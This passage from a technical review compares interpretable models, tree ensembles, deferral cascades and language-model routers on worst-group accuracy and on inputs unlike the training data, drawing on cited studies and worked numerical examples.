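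Tree ensembles matched or beat the methods designed for fairness or robustness on worst-group accuracy, although they weren't trained to improve it. A specialised method scored higher in only two cases, one on Adult Income and one on crime data, and neither difference was statistically significant. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than neural networks trained for the worst case, both on average and on the worst group. It also took far less computing time. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on one processor, while 3,250 runs of one robust method took 58 days of GPU time.

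Average and worst-group accuracy also rose together, with a median correlation of 0.87 across configurations of the same kind of model. So for tabular data and large demographic groups, average accuracy predicts worst-group accuracy better than the image results suggest. It is a weaker predictor for small groups, which a split into four groups by two attributes can easily hide.

A forest or boosted ensemble already does well on the worst group, so it is harder for a hybrid to improve on its opaque part. It is unclear whether the readable part would do equally well, because Gardner and colleagues tested no single small trees or rule lists and don't know why the ensembles did well. They suggest that trees may suit differences between groups in tabular data, or that the benefit may come from combining many trees. Only the first explanation would give any reason to expect the same from a small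 readable tree.

Newer evidence comes from tabular foundation models, neural networks that learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions on a new one without retraining. In *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models*, Tanna, Desai and colleagues (2026) combined six of them in several ways. The best single model had a worst-group accuracy of 80.2%. The most elaborate ensemble reached 80.3% but took 253 times as much computation, and two simpler ensembles reached only 77.6%. One of the simpler ensembles matched the best single model's average accuracy across the main set of 153 tasks, so combining models can lower worst-group accuracy without changing the average. Tanna and colleagues say the elaborate ensemble's group robustness justifies the extra computation. That holds only in comparison with the other ensembles, since the 0.1-point gain over the best single model could easily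 be noise. The six models tended to fail on the same inputs, which left little for any combination to correct. The study included no tree models or readable models.

### Direct measurements on hybrids

Ghosh and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they tried their hybrid of logical formulas and a neural network on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network correctly classified 96% of waterbirds on water and 67% of those on land.

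Ghosh and colleagues extracted a hybrid from this network and read its formulas. The formulas for misclassified waterbirds included forest as a feature, which showed that the network relied on the background. The researchers then retrained the network with extra layers that remove the influence of the background, extracted a second hybrid, and checked that its formulas no longer included background features.

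| System | Average accuracy | Reported worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Repaired network alone | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Hybrid extracted from the repaired network | 90.2% | 92.1% |

On the worst group, the hybrid was much more accurate than the ordinary network but less accurate than the repaired network it came from. The improvement therefore came from the repair, and routing lost some of it. Readability did help people see what to repair. The hybrid's reported worst-group accuracy is also higher than its average over all groups, which is impossible. Ghosh and colleagues separately give accuracies of 89% to 91% for waterbirds on the two backgrounds, so the true worst-group figure is probably 90% or lower, which would make the loss from routing larger.

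There seems to be no published measurement of worst-group accuracy for rule-based hybrids. Jabbar Zare and colleagues could easily make one, because they already have thousands of trained models, group labels and public code. They would only need to count correct answers by group for the hybrid, the rules and the forest. COMPAS is too small for a precise result. A test set of a fifth of its 7,214 records has about 1,440 people, and a group that makes up a tenth of them has 144, so an accuracy of 65% would have a standard error of four percentage points. In the employment data, such a group would have about 4,200 test records and a standard error of about 0.7 points, small enough to detect a difference of a few points.

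## Cascades that defer when the first model is unsure

Some hybrids route by the first model's confidence rather than by the features of the input. They are usually cascades, in which each model except the last defers to the next when its highest predicted probability falls below a threshold. This rule is popular because it requires no retraining and no information about the later models.

Researchers have developed most cascades to save money by running an expensive model only on the inputs that need it, so they tend to measure average accuracy at a given cost. A few of their results are also relevant to worst-case accuracy, mainly for a rare class of inputs and for questions that few models get right.

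### The best deferral rule

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out which inputs a cascade of two models should defer. For an input x, let η₁(x) be the probability that the first model's answer is right and η₂(x) the probability that the second model's answer is right. Let c be the cost of one deferral, measured on the same scale as errors. The aim is to minimise

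share of inputs answered wrongly + c × share of inputs deferred.

Deferring x lowers the chance of an error by η₂(x) − η₁(x) and adds a cost of c. The best rule is therefore to defer whenever

η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c.

The usual rule looks only at the first model's estimate of η₁(x) and ignores the second model.

Suppose a hospital uses a cascade on two equally common kinds of scan. On blurred scans, both models are right 55% of the time. On sharp scans of an unusual condition, the first model is right 70% of the time and the second 95%. Deferring therefore raises accuracy only on the sharp scans, by 25 percentage points. With c = 0.05, the best rule defers only those scans, and the system is right on 75% of all scans. The usual rule with a threshold of 0.6 defers only the blurred scans, and the system is right on 62.5%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 also brings accuracy to 75%, but the second model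 then processes every scan.

The extra deferrals in this example waste money without causing errors. If the second model were right on only 40% of blurred scans, deferring everything would lower average accuracy from 75% to 67.5% and accuracy on blurred scans from 55% to 40%.

If both probabilities were known exactly, the best rule would protect accuracy within groups as well as on average. It never defers to a model that is less likely to be right, and it keeps the first model's answer only if the second model's advantage is c or less. In any group defined by features available to the router, the system would be at least as accurate as the first model and at most c less accurate than the second. With c = 0, it would match or beat the better model in every such group. Jitkrittum and colleagues consider only the average, but this guarantee follows from their formula. The guarantee doesn't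 extend to groups defined partly by the right answer, such as the blond men in CelebA, because the router doesn't have that answer. Real systems also have to estimate both probabilities, and the errors can be worse for some groups than for others.

### When the first model's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues also give a condition under which the usual rule is as accurate as the best one at every rate of deferral. The condition is that ranking all inputs by η₁(x), the first model's chance of being right, gives the same order as ranking them by η₁(x) − η₂(x), its advantage over the second model. They describe this condition as necessary too, but they prove only that it is sufficient.

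The rankings always match if the second model is equally reliable on every input. If it were right on 95% of both kinds of scan, deferring would gain 40 points on blurred scans and 25 on sharp ones, so it would make sense to defer the blurred scans first. The rankings can also match when the second model's reliability varies a little. If it were right on 90% of blurred scans and 95% of sharp ones, the gains would be 35 and 25 points, which keeps the same order. In the original example the gains are 0 and 25, so the order is reversed.

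Jitkrittum and colleagues put a tiny neural network in front of a highly accurate one on handwritten digits, and the usual rule of deferring when the first model is unsure was competitive with more elaborate rules. That rule may therefore be enough for a hybrid whose opaque model is almost always right. It looks less promising on COMPAS, where people with identical records often have different outcomes. A readable model would be unsure about many of them, and the forest might do no better.

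### Three failure cases

Deferring when the first model is unsure can fail if the second model is a specialist, the training labels are noisy, or the data change. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested each case on photographs, using pairs of neural networks, and plotted average accuracy against the share of images deferred. They didn't measure accuracy on the worst group.

The first network learned all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second, a specialist, was a larger network trained on all the images from the 119 dog categories and a varying share of the others. When its training included all the other images, the usual rule of deferring when the first network was unsure worked well. When it included only 4% or 2% of them, the rule kept sending the specialist non-dog images, on which it was likely to do worse. Dogs make up about 12% of the categories,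 so if a system defers 30% of images, most of them must be non-dog images, which the specialist handles badly.

Comparing the two networks' confidence did much better here, but it is only a diagnostic, because running the second network on every image removes the cascade's saving in computation. It can also mislead, since a network trained only on dogs was sometimes highly confident about images that contained no dog.

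**Label noise.** In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of 0, 10 or 25 categories. Neither network could learn those categories properly. The first network had low confidence on their images, so the usual rule deferred them for no benefit. With 25 noisy categories and a limit of 25% on deferrals, a system could use every deferral on images that neither network can classify. The usual rule also underperformed on another image set with a noise rate of 60%.

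**Distribution shift.** Some categories kept 500 training images each, and the rest had only 50. All categories were equally common in the test data. In the most extreme version, 75 of the 100 categories were rare in training, so they made up 23% of the training images but 75% of the test images. The second, larger network did better on the rare categories, but the usual rule couldn't account for this because it ignores that network. The usual rule's disadvantage grew as the training data became more uneven.

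Noise mainly wastes deferrals, while deferring to a specialist can turn right answers into wrong ones. The shift experiment is the closest of the three to a worst-case test because rare categories count fully towards the result.

### Learned deferral rules

The remedy that Jitkrittum and colleagues propose is to learn when deferral helps. They run both models once on a set of labelled examples and train a small third model, which sees only the first model's outputs, to predict one of three things:

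1. whether exactly one model is right, and which one (+1 for the second model, −1 for the first, 0 if both are right or both wrong)
2. the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the right answer
3. the second model's confidence, to compare with the first model's

In use, the system defers when the predicted benefit is large enough, so it can decide without running the second model. In the dog experiment, the learned rules mostly deferred dogs. With noisy labels, they stopped deferring images on which the first network had extremely low confidence. Under the shift, a rule with the first target picked out images from the rare categories.

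A learned rule can do no better than the usual one if the first model's outputs carry no information about where the second model succeeds. It can also overfit. When the dog specialist's training included 8% of the other images, its strengths were harder to predict, and a rule with the first target did well on its training examples but poorly on new images. This happened even though the third model had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units.

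Jitkrittum and colleagues call the improvements from learned rules significant, but Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, see little improvement over ordinary confidence in the same experiments. The results are shown as curves, so it is hard to tell how many points of accuracy separate the two methods.

Learning a deferral rule should be easier if the first model is a small decision tree. Everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same probability, so a confidence threshold defers whole leaves, and the router stays readable. The designer can also compare the two models' accuracy in each leaf. If the tree is right for 70% of the people in a leaf and the forest for 71%, deferring them gains almost nothing. If the forest is right for 85%, deferral is worthwhile, even if the tree is more confident there than elsewhere. But the forest may do worse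 for a small group within a leaf, and one figure per leaf would not show this.

### Confident mistakes

Errors that the first model makes with high confidence never reach the second model, and Jones and colleagues found that these errors can cluster in particular groups. Raising the threshold helps only if the wrong answers have lower confidence than most of the right ones. If the errors have a confidence of 0.97, a threshold high enough to catch them may defer nearly everything. A learned rule can correct some overconfidence, for example by deferring whenever the first model predicts a category that it often gets wrong. But if the first model gives the same probabilities for two inputs, a rule that uses only those probabilities must treat them alike, even if the model is usually right for one input's group and usually wrong for the other's.

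Jitkrittum and colleagues show in their calibration plots that the second model was less likely to correct an error than the first model's low confidence suggested, which leads to wasted deferrals. They didn't measure how often the first model made confident errors that were not deferred.

### Logistic regression before larger models

Most cascades consist entirely of neural networks. *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception. Its system classifies a stream of texts using a logistic regression, which is usually readable, then BERT (110 million parameters), then a large language model, either GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2 70B.

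The system needs no human labels. At first, every text goes to the large model, and the two smaller models learn from its answers. Each smaller model has a small neural network that learns to predict when that model's answer would differ from the large model's. The system defers if a difference seems more likely than not. As the smaller models improve, they handle more of the stream.

The next table shows average accuracy with GPT-3.5 as the last model. The last column gives the maximum share of test texts that GPT-3.5 could process, calculated from the limit on calls. The logistic regression in each row was trained on the same number of GPT-3.5 answers.

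| Task | Logistic regression alone | GPT-3.5 alone | Cascade | Maximum share sent to GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 87.0% | 94.2% | 93.0% | 42% |
| Hate speech or not | 80.2% | 83.3% | 82.7% | 11% |
| Which of seven emotions | 48.9% | 70.3% | 69.8% | 70% |
| True or false claim | 57.1% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 86% |

The cascade came within two points of GPT-3.5 on each task. The savings were large only on tasks where the simple models did well. They were small on true-or-false claims, where the logistic regression was only slightly better than guessing, so most claims had to be passed to a later model.

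These results show lower costs, but they don't show two models correcting each other's errors. The training treats the large model as always right, although GPT-3.5 was wrong on 30% of the emotion texts. The smaller models therefore learn some of its mistakes, which adds to the shared errors that no router can fix. With Llama as the last model, the cascade scored 77.7% on true-or-false claims, against 77.2% for Llama alone, a difference of only about 19 claims in 3,256.

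Much of the system is also opaque. In one hate-speech run, after nearly 5,000 posts, the logistic regression was handling 30% of posts and BERT 60%. Even for that 30%, a neural network selected the logistic regression to answer.

The hate-speech data also provide rare evidence on a worst group, because only about one post in nine is hateful. Nie and colleagues report recall, which here means accuracy on the hateful posts. The logistic regression in this table learned from 4,900 of the large model's answers.

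| System | With GPT-3.5: all posts | With GPT-3.5: hateful posts | With Llama 2: all posts | With Llama 2: hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Logistic regression alone | 85.0% | 45.6% | 81.5% | 49.9% |
| Cascade, up to 600 calls to the large model | 82.7% | 82.4% | 78.3% | 63.1% |
| Cascade, up to 2,700 calls | 85.4% | 77.2% | 78.3% | 76.5% |
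| Cascade, up to 4,900 calls | 83.3% | 81.0% | 78.3% | 82.0% |

With Llama, the cascade's average accuracy was the same at all three call limits, but its accuracy on hateful posts ranged from 63% to 82%. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that 600 calls were enough. With GPT-3.5 and up to 2,700 calls, the cascade was two points more accurate on average than GPT-3.5 alone, but it missed six more of every hundred hateful posts.

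No cascade with GPT-3.5 had better worst-group accuracy than GPT-3.5 alone. The logistic regression was right on about 90% of the posts that weren't hateful, compared with about 83% for GPT-3.5, but it was much less accurate than GPT-3.5 on hateful posts, where the cascade needed to improve. When the cascade could make up to 4,900 calls to Llama, its worst-group accuracy was about half a percentage point higher than Llama's. That difference could easily be chance, and the limit allowed Llama to process over 90% of the posts.

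Nie and colleagues reordered the film reviews to simulate distribution shift. Sorting them from shortest to longest lowered average accuracy by about half a point with GPT-3.5 and a third of a point with Llama. Holding back reviews of comedies until the end raised average accuracy slightly. The system could keep learning from the large model during the shift, which a fixed hybrid couldn't do. These figures also cover the whole stream, so accuracy could have dropped temporarily when the comedies began.

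### Richer signals of confidence

Warren and Dras tried to give the router the information about the second model that the usual rule lacks. Their cascade has two versions of Llama 2, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and answers multiple-choice questions. The router uses two signals:

1. It looks inside the small model and records which answer each layer favours. An answer that leads through many layers may be more reliable than one that emerges only at the end.
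2. A much smaller language model reads the question and estimates how confident the large model would be.

A random forest combines these signals to predict whether the small model is wrong and the large one is right. This is close to the best rule found by Jitkrittum and colleagues.

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy averaged over all rates of deferral was 52.9% with random deferral, 54.1% with the usual rule and 55.4% with both signals. Replacing the estimate with the large model's actual confidence would have raised accuracy to 55.9%. Using both signals beat the usual rule on all five test sets, but on two of them the first signal alone did slightly better than the two together.

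The main benefit was again less computation. On one set of hard science questions, the new router matched the usual rule's accuracy while deferring 8.6% of questions instead of 20%, which cut total computation by 29%. Across the test sets and two levels of deferral, the reduction ranged from 6% to 42.5%. Warren and Dras didn't measure accuracy by group or under attack.

Only part of this method would carry over to a hybrid with a readable first model. A rule list has no hidden layers to inspect, but a separate model could still estimate from the input whether the opaque model is likely to be right. If that separate model were a neural network, the routing would no longer be readable.

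### Routers between language models

Other routers choose among several language models before any of them answers. None of these models is interpretable, but the research tests whether a router can beat the best single model, which also matters for hybrids. The results are mixed, and the gains are small.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models. They found that some models were better at mathematics and others at code, but several routers, including a commercial one, failed to beat the best single model. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists average scores from the benchmark's accuracy-only experiments, which used 20 small models. The best single model scored 68.0%, one router 61.3% and the best router 71.9%. Using the best model for each dataset would have scored 73.1%, and a perfect choice for each question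 91.6%. Li and colleagues identified the best models for these comparisons after seeing the results, which makes those models slightly harder to beat.

The weakness is clearer on questions that few models can answer. On the 410 questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, two of the leading routers answered only 24.6% and 23.2% correctly. Picking a model at random would have given at most 15%. These figures measure accuracy in bad cases, but the researchers could identify those cases only after running every model.

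In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The five best routers were within about 0.2 points of each other on average, and even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router. On one benchmark, the 13% of questions that few models got right accounted for 64% of the shortfall. Lu and colleagues think routers mostly learn which models are good overall, not which model will be right on a particular question. Ten times more training data, larger text encoders and further training raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

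Some of the gap to a perfect router could be luck, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Lu and colleagues checked this on one benchmark by sampling ten answers per question and using the majority result. About 93% of the gap remained, so luck explains little of it on that benchmark.

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, found much less room for a sophisticated router. Lee ran 14 models on 294 questions twice, and 5.37% of the individual scores changed between runs. Counting only answers that were right both times, the best single model missed 29 questions that another model got right. A fixed table that assigns one model to each type of task got 21 of these right. Overall, the table answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 for $7.69. Anyone can read such a table, so in this case a readable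 router improved average accuracy and more than halved the cost. This fits the result from the larger benchmark, where choosing a model by dataset reached 73.1% and no learned router did as well.

Routers did worse on questions unlike their training data. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on such questions when cost didn't matter. To beat it, a router would have to identify questions that the best model gets wrong and a generally weaker one gets right. A hybrid of interpretable and opaque models has to do the same to improve on its opaque model when that model is more accurate overall.

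## Whether simple models are safer on unfamiliar inputs

Some simple models fail less badly than complex ones on inputs unlike their training data, but others don't, and interpretability is a poor guide to which ones do. This matters when designing a combined system because routers also tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs. A designer might therefore prefer to send all such inputs to the interpretable model, which assumes that it will fail less badly than the complex one.

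### The largest gap between two models

Part of the question can be settled by calculation. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, measure how far a model can depart from one that people already trust. They call this the maximum deviation:

maximum deviation = the maximum, over all x in a set C, of D(f(x), f₀(x)).

Here f is the model being assessed, f₀ is the trusted reference model, and D measures how much their outputs differ. The reference could be a long-established credit score, a small decision tree that engineers have checked, or a model that has been in use for years. The set C should contain every input the model could receive, however unlikely, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

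The result describes worst-case disagreement between the two models, not worst-case accuracy. Two models that make the same mistake have a deviation of zero. A large deviation may also mean the new model is right and the trusted one is wrong, so Wei and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate.

Suppose the reference model is a tree with two leaves that predicts a price of 200,000 for houses of up to 100 square metres and 400,000 for larger ones. The other model is linear and predicts 3,000 per square metre. The training data contain houses of 40 to 160 square metres. Within each leaf, the tree's prediction is constant and the linear model's rises steadily, so we can find the largest gap between them over this range by checking the two ends of each leaf, four points in total.

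| Floor area (m²) | Tree | Linear model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Just over 100 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| 160 | 400,000 | 480,000 | 80,000 |

The maximum deviation between the linear model and the tree is 100,000 over the training range, 800,000 if C extends to 400 square metres, and 2.6 million if it extends to 1,000. It grows because the linear prediction can increase without limit, while the tree predicts only 200,000 or 400,000.

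Which model is safer depends on why the input is unfamiliar. If a clerk types 1,000 for a house of 100 square metres, the linear model's prediction jumps from 300,000 to 3 million, while the tree's only doubles because its outputs are limited. But if a house really is 400 square metres, the tree's prediction of 400,000 is probably far too low, and the linear model's may be about right.

Opaque models can have limited outputs too. A random forest averages the leaf values of its trees, so it can't predict anything outside their range. A linear regression has no such limit, so in a hybrid of the two, the interpretable model is the one that can make extreme, badly wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

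A logistic regression can become far too confident on inputs outside the range of its training data. Suppose its log-odds of rearrest are half the number of prior arrests, minus 2. Someone with 10 arrests gets a probability of 95%, and someone with 30 gets 99.9998%, even if nobody in the training data had more than 10. A router that keeps the simple model's confident answers would keep this one. Wang and Lin's linear hybrid passes only middling scores to the opaque model, so inputs with extreme scores stay with the linear part. Rule lists can also apply to people unlike any in the training data. The first COMPAS rule applies to a 95-year-old with no prior crimes, whether or not the training data included anyone of that age.

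### Exact answers and bounds

How easy it is to find the maximum deviation depends on the type of model. For two trees, the method compares only the leaves that overlap, so trees with 8 and 10 leaves need at most 80 comparisons. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. A linear model is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines. If the reference is a tree, the method finds the highest and lowest points of each curve within each of the tree's leaves, then sums the highest points and the lowest points separately. The work grows only in proportion to the number of features.

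Forests are harder because each input falls into one leaf of every tree. A forest of 100 trees with 8 leaves each has up to 8^100 combinations of leaves, though many are impossible. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues rules out combinations in groups. If it reaches its time limit, which was two hours in their experiments, it returns a lower and an upper bound.

Wei and colleagues offer no tailored method for neural networks. Existing verification tools check one network against a constant, mostly in small neighbourhoods around known inputs. Replacing the network with a readable approximation helps only if someone can bound the approximation's error everywhere, and Wei and colleagues know of no explanation method that provides such a bound. Readable models therefore have the advantage of being easier to check, but the check can still reveal a large gap.

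### Mortgage applications

The main case study uses American mortgage applications from 2018. Because lenders approved nearly 93% of them, Wei and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on approved and on denied applications. A reference tree with eight leaves scored 70.9%, while additive models reached 72.3% and logistic regressions 67.6%. A lender that trusted the tree might consider switching to an additive model, and would want to know where the two disagree most.

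The additive model's probability of approval was furthest above the tree's for applicants whose debts were above 52% of their income. The tree gives these applicants a low chance, but the additive model puts a lot of weight on whether they had requested preapproval. An expert might well prefer the tree's prediction here.

The largest gaps in the other direction were in a leaf where the tree gives every applicant a 65.2% chance. The additive model gave a much lower chance to applicants who had an income of at most $28,500, high debts, and a loan as large as the property's value. An expert might prefer the additive model here, since the tree does not distinguish these applicants from stronger ones in the same leaf.

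The search also found a probable flaw in an additive model trained on the Adult Income data. Its curve for capital losses dips sharply between $1,598 and $1,759, although people who report such losses usually have high incomes. A person can see the dip on a plot but might not have looked there without the search.

Wei and colleagues then widened C from the test applications to larger and larger neighbourhoods around them. The maximum deviation grew for logistic regressions and additive models, so a test on held-out records alone would have understated it. It stayed constant for trees and forests. On the income data, however, the upper bound for forests rose quickly as C grew.

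The effect of size depended on the type of model. On the mortgage data, a tree with 10 leaves stayed close to the reference, but deviation increased rapidly as trees got larger. On the income data, adding trees to a forest lowered the upper bound on deviation, possibly because averaging more trees makes predictions smoother. A more complex model can therefore stay closer to the reference than a simpler one.

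### Scientific data outside the training clusters

When two models disagree, only experiments can show which is right. *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) compared very simple linear regressions with random forests and small neural networks on nine datasets. The tasks included predicting concrete strength, the melting temperature of compounds and fish weight.

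Each regression had a single input, built by an automated search. The search raised measurements to various powers or took their logarithms, then multiplied two to five of the results together. It tried 500,000 combinations for each split of the data and kept the one most closely correlated with the target on a validation set. One of the formulas for concrete was

cement^(1/2) × age^(1/4) / (fine aggregate^(1/2) × water^(3/2)).

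An engineer can read this directly: more cement and a longer curing time go with stronger concrete, and more water with weaker concrete.

To test extrapolation, Muckley and colleagues grouped similar records into clusters and assigned whole clusters to training, validation or testing. They repeated this ten times per dataset and also made ten ordinary random splits. They divided each model's typical error by the standard deviation of the test values, so a score of 0 is perfect and always predicting the test average would score 1.

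| Test data | Linear regression, median error | Black boxes, median error | Comparisons won by the linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| New clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | About 40% |

Muckley and colleagues conclude that simple linear models may be preferable for many extrapolation problems, since they are nearly as accurate as black boxes and much easier to use. That is reasonable for a scientist choosing one model, but it is weaker support for using a linear model as a fallback, because the accuracy gap narrowed mainly through the black boxes getting worse. With errors of around 0.8, neither kind of model did much better than predicting the average. Switching to the linear regression on every new cluster would have slightly raised the typical error.

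The results behind these averages differed widely between tasks. For fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules, the linear regression almost always beat the black boxes on new clusters. In both cases the search had found a formula that closely matched the target, with a squared correlation above 0.85. A formula that captures the real relationship between a fish's size and its weight, for example, has a good chance of holding for larger or smaller fish.

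The comparison somewhat favoured the linear regressions because the validation clusters were also outside the training data, so the search could choose a formula that worked in a second region. The black boxes used default settings and were not tuned on those clusters. The medians also show little about the worst failures, and the researchers left out errors above 5 when they calculated the spread of results.

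The formulas may also help without a router. When Muckley and colleagues gave the black boxes the best formula as an extra input, the black boxes usually extrapolated better than before or equally well.

In physics, there can be stronger grounds for trusting a simple formula on new inputs. Many physical laws make the response at one point a weighted sum of influences from every other point:

u(x) = ∫ ψ(x, ξ) f(ξ) dξ,

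where f is the influence, such as a force or a heat source, and ψ is the weight. Arzani, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and generalizing deep learning in physics-based problems with functional linear models*, fit models of this form to problems involving solids, fluids and transport. They choose ψ from a library of candidate functions, and can train the model on the data or on the answers of a neural network. The models were about as accurate as the networks and could do better on unfamiliar inputs. This gives some support to a simple fallback in physics, but a linear model of reoffending has no comparable theory behind it.

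### Records from other populations

Most hybrids work on records about people. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) introduces a benchmark for such data, with 15 yes-or-no tasks in which the test records come from a different population than the training records. The table shows how much the average accuracy of a well-tuned boosted tree ensemble changed on six of the tasks.

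| Task | What differs in the new population | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers the next question correctly | School | −34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home-equity loan | Estimated risk level | −22.6 |
| Low-income person has public health insurance | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| Child has high blood lead levels | Household poverty | −5.1 |
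| Citizen votes in a presidential election | Region | −2.6 |

These drops show how badly an opaque part can do in a new population. They aren't typical of all data, though, because Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks with a statistically significant change.

Across the tasks and 19 methods, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data had a correlation of 0.81. No method consistently beat the ordinary ones. Some methods designed for robustness lost less accuracy in the new population, but they were less accurate on familiar data. If readable models follow the same trend, falling back on a less accurate rule list would usually reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data. That remains a guess, because the study tested only neural networks and boosted tree ensembles, with no linear models, rule lists or small trees.

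Accuracy on familiar data and the change in the share of positive cases together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar data. This is a particular concern for rule lists, because each rule gives everyone it covers the same answer. Suppose a rule predicts "no" for a group in which 90% of the true answers are "no". If that share falls to 60% in a new population, so does the rule's accuracy. On the same group, a forest that is right on 95% of the "no" cases and 50% of the "yes" cases would start with nearly the same accuracy as the rule, 90.5%, but would fall only to 77%, 17 points above the rule.

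Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models, the kind that Tanna and colleagues combined, on three TableShift tasks. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how often it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one. The shift to a new population lowered this score by 0.003 to 0.060, and models that did better on familiar data tended to do better after the shift. On home-equity loans, however, two models with middling scores on familiar data had the best scores on the new population.

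That small decline in ranking contrasts with the 22.6 points of accuracy that the tree ensemble lost on the same loan task. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that some of the lost accuracy may come from a cutoff that no longer suits the new population. If so, adjusting the cutoff might help more than switching models.

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly testing structured models against opaque ones. Their additive model has a smooth curve for each feature and a smooth surface for each pair of features. On 40 regression datasets, they cut a connected hole out of the middle of the data, trained the models on the rest and tested them inside the hole. They used an automated search to look for holes that made the task progressively harder. The additive model lost statistically significantly less performance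 than LightGBM, a boosted tree ensemble (p = 0.006). A likely reason is that a smooth curve can bridge a hole, while a tree ensemble fills it with flat steps learned at the edges.

Dimitriadis and colleagues say their model outperformed LightGBM under shift, but their statistical test compares how much performance the models lost. A model whose error rises from 0.30 to 0.45 loses less than one whose error rises from 0.20 to 0.40, but is still less accurate. The holes also lie inside the range of the data, and the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so the results don't cover a change such as a new law that affects who reoffends. The additive model isn't easy to read either, since with 20 features it would have 20 curves and 190 surfaces.

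### What averaging does to readability

A designer who doesn't know which model to trust on unfamiliar inputs could average their predictions. For the mistyped house of 1,000 square metres, the average is 1.7 million, which is better than 3 million but still far too high. Averaging can also make a system harder to interpret, even when each model in it is interpretable.

Averaging two linear regressions doesn't make them harder to interpret, because the result is also a linear regression. If one predicts 2,000 per square metre and the other 4,000, their average predicts 3,000. Voting can make interpretation harder. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines how hard it is for a computer to explain the result of a vote. One kind of explanation is a set of features that fixes the answer whatever the other features are. Another is the smallest change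 to the input that would change the answer.

For a single linear model, a computer can quickly check the first kind and find the second. For a vote between just two linear models, both tasks are intractable, meaning that the running time of every known method grows explosively with the number of features in the worst case. The proof relies on the hard problem of finding numbers in a long list that add up to an exact total. If the total is 16, one linear model can test whether a sum is at least 16, and another whether it is at most 16. A system that answers "yes" only when both models do therefore tests whether the sum is exactly 16.

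For trees, by contrast, most kinds of explanation remain manageable if the number of trees is small and fixed, because a vote among k trees with m leaves each has at most m^k combinations of leaves. That is 512 combinations for three trees with eight leaves each, and about a billion for ten trees of the same size. Making the trees smaller doesn't help much if there are many of them, so Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

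These results concern the worst case for a computer, and people have different limits. With ten yes-or-no features, a computer can try all 1,024 possible inputs, even for two linear models. But writing three eight-leaf trees as a single tree could take 512 leaves, too many to read comfortably. A router avoids this problem for the prediction itself because only one model produces it.

When models predict probabilities, the result of combining them depends on whether the log-odds or the probabilities are averaged. Suppose each prior arrest adds 0.4 to the log-odds of rearrest in one logistic regression and 0.8 in another. Averaging the log-odds gives a third logistic regression, in which each arrest adds 0.6 and so multiplies the odds by 1.82 for everyone. If the probabilities are averaged instead, the effect of an arrest on the odds varies from person to person.

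*Deep Interpretable Ensembles* (Kook, Götschi and colleagues, 2022) extends the first approach to many other models. The method converts each prediction to a scale on which the model's effects add up, averages the predictions on that scale, and converts the result back. The combined model has the same readable structure as its members and is at least as good as they are on average. In experiments, it performed about as well as ordinary averaging.

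Kook and colleagues also prove that in special cases the method minimises the worst-case prediction error. "Worst case" means the least favourable outcome for a given prediction, measured against the members' average error, so the proof doesn't cover small groups or new populations. The method also can't make an opaque member interpretable.

### When to fall back on the simple part

A fallback policy needs a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Rule lists and confidence thresholds don't provide one, and deferral by confidence did worse under distribution shift in the experiments of Jitkrittum and colleagues. A simple check tests whether each feature lies within its training range. This would catch the house of 1,000 square metres but miss a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job, because each value is ordinary on its own.

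The designer also needs evidence that the simple model does better on unfamiliar inputs. One way to get it is to hold out each region, hospital or year in turn, as Muckley and colleagues did with clusters, and compare the models' worst results as well as their averages.

| Held-out region | Error of the simple part | Error of the opaque part |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| East | 0.8 | 0.5 |
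| South | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.77 |

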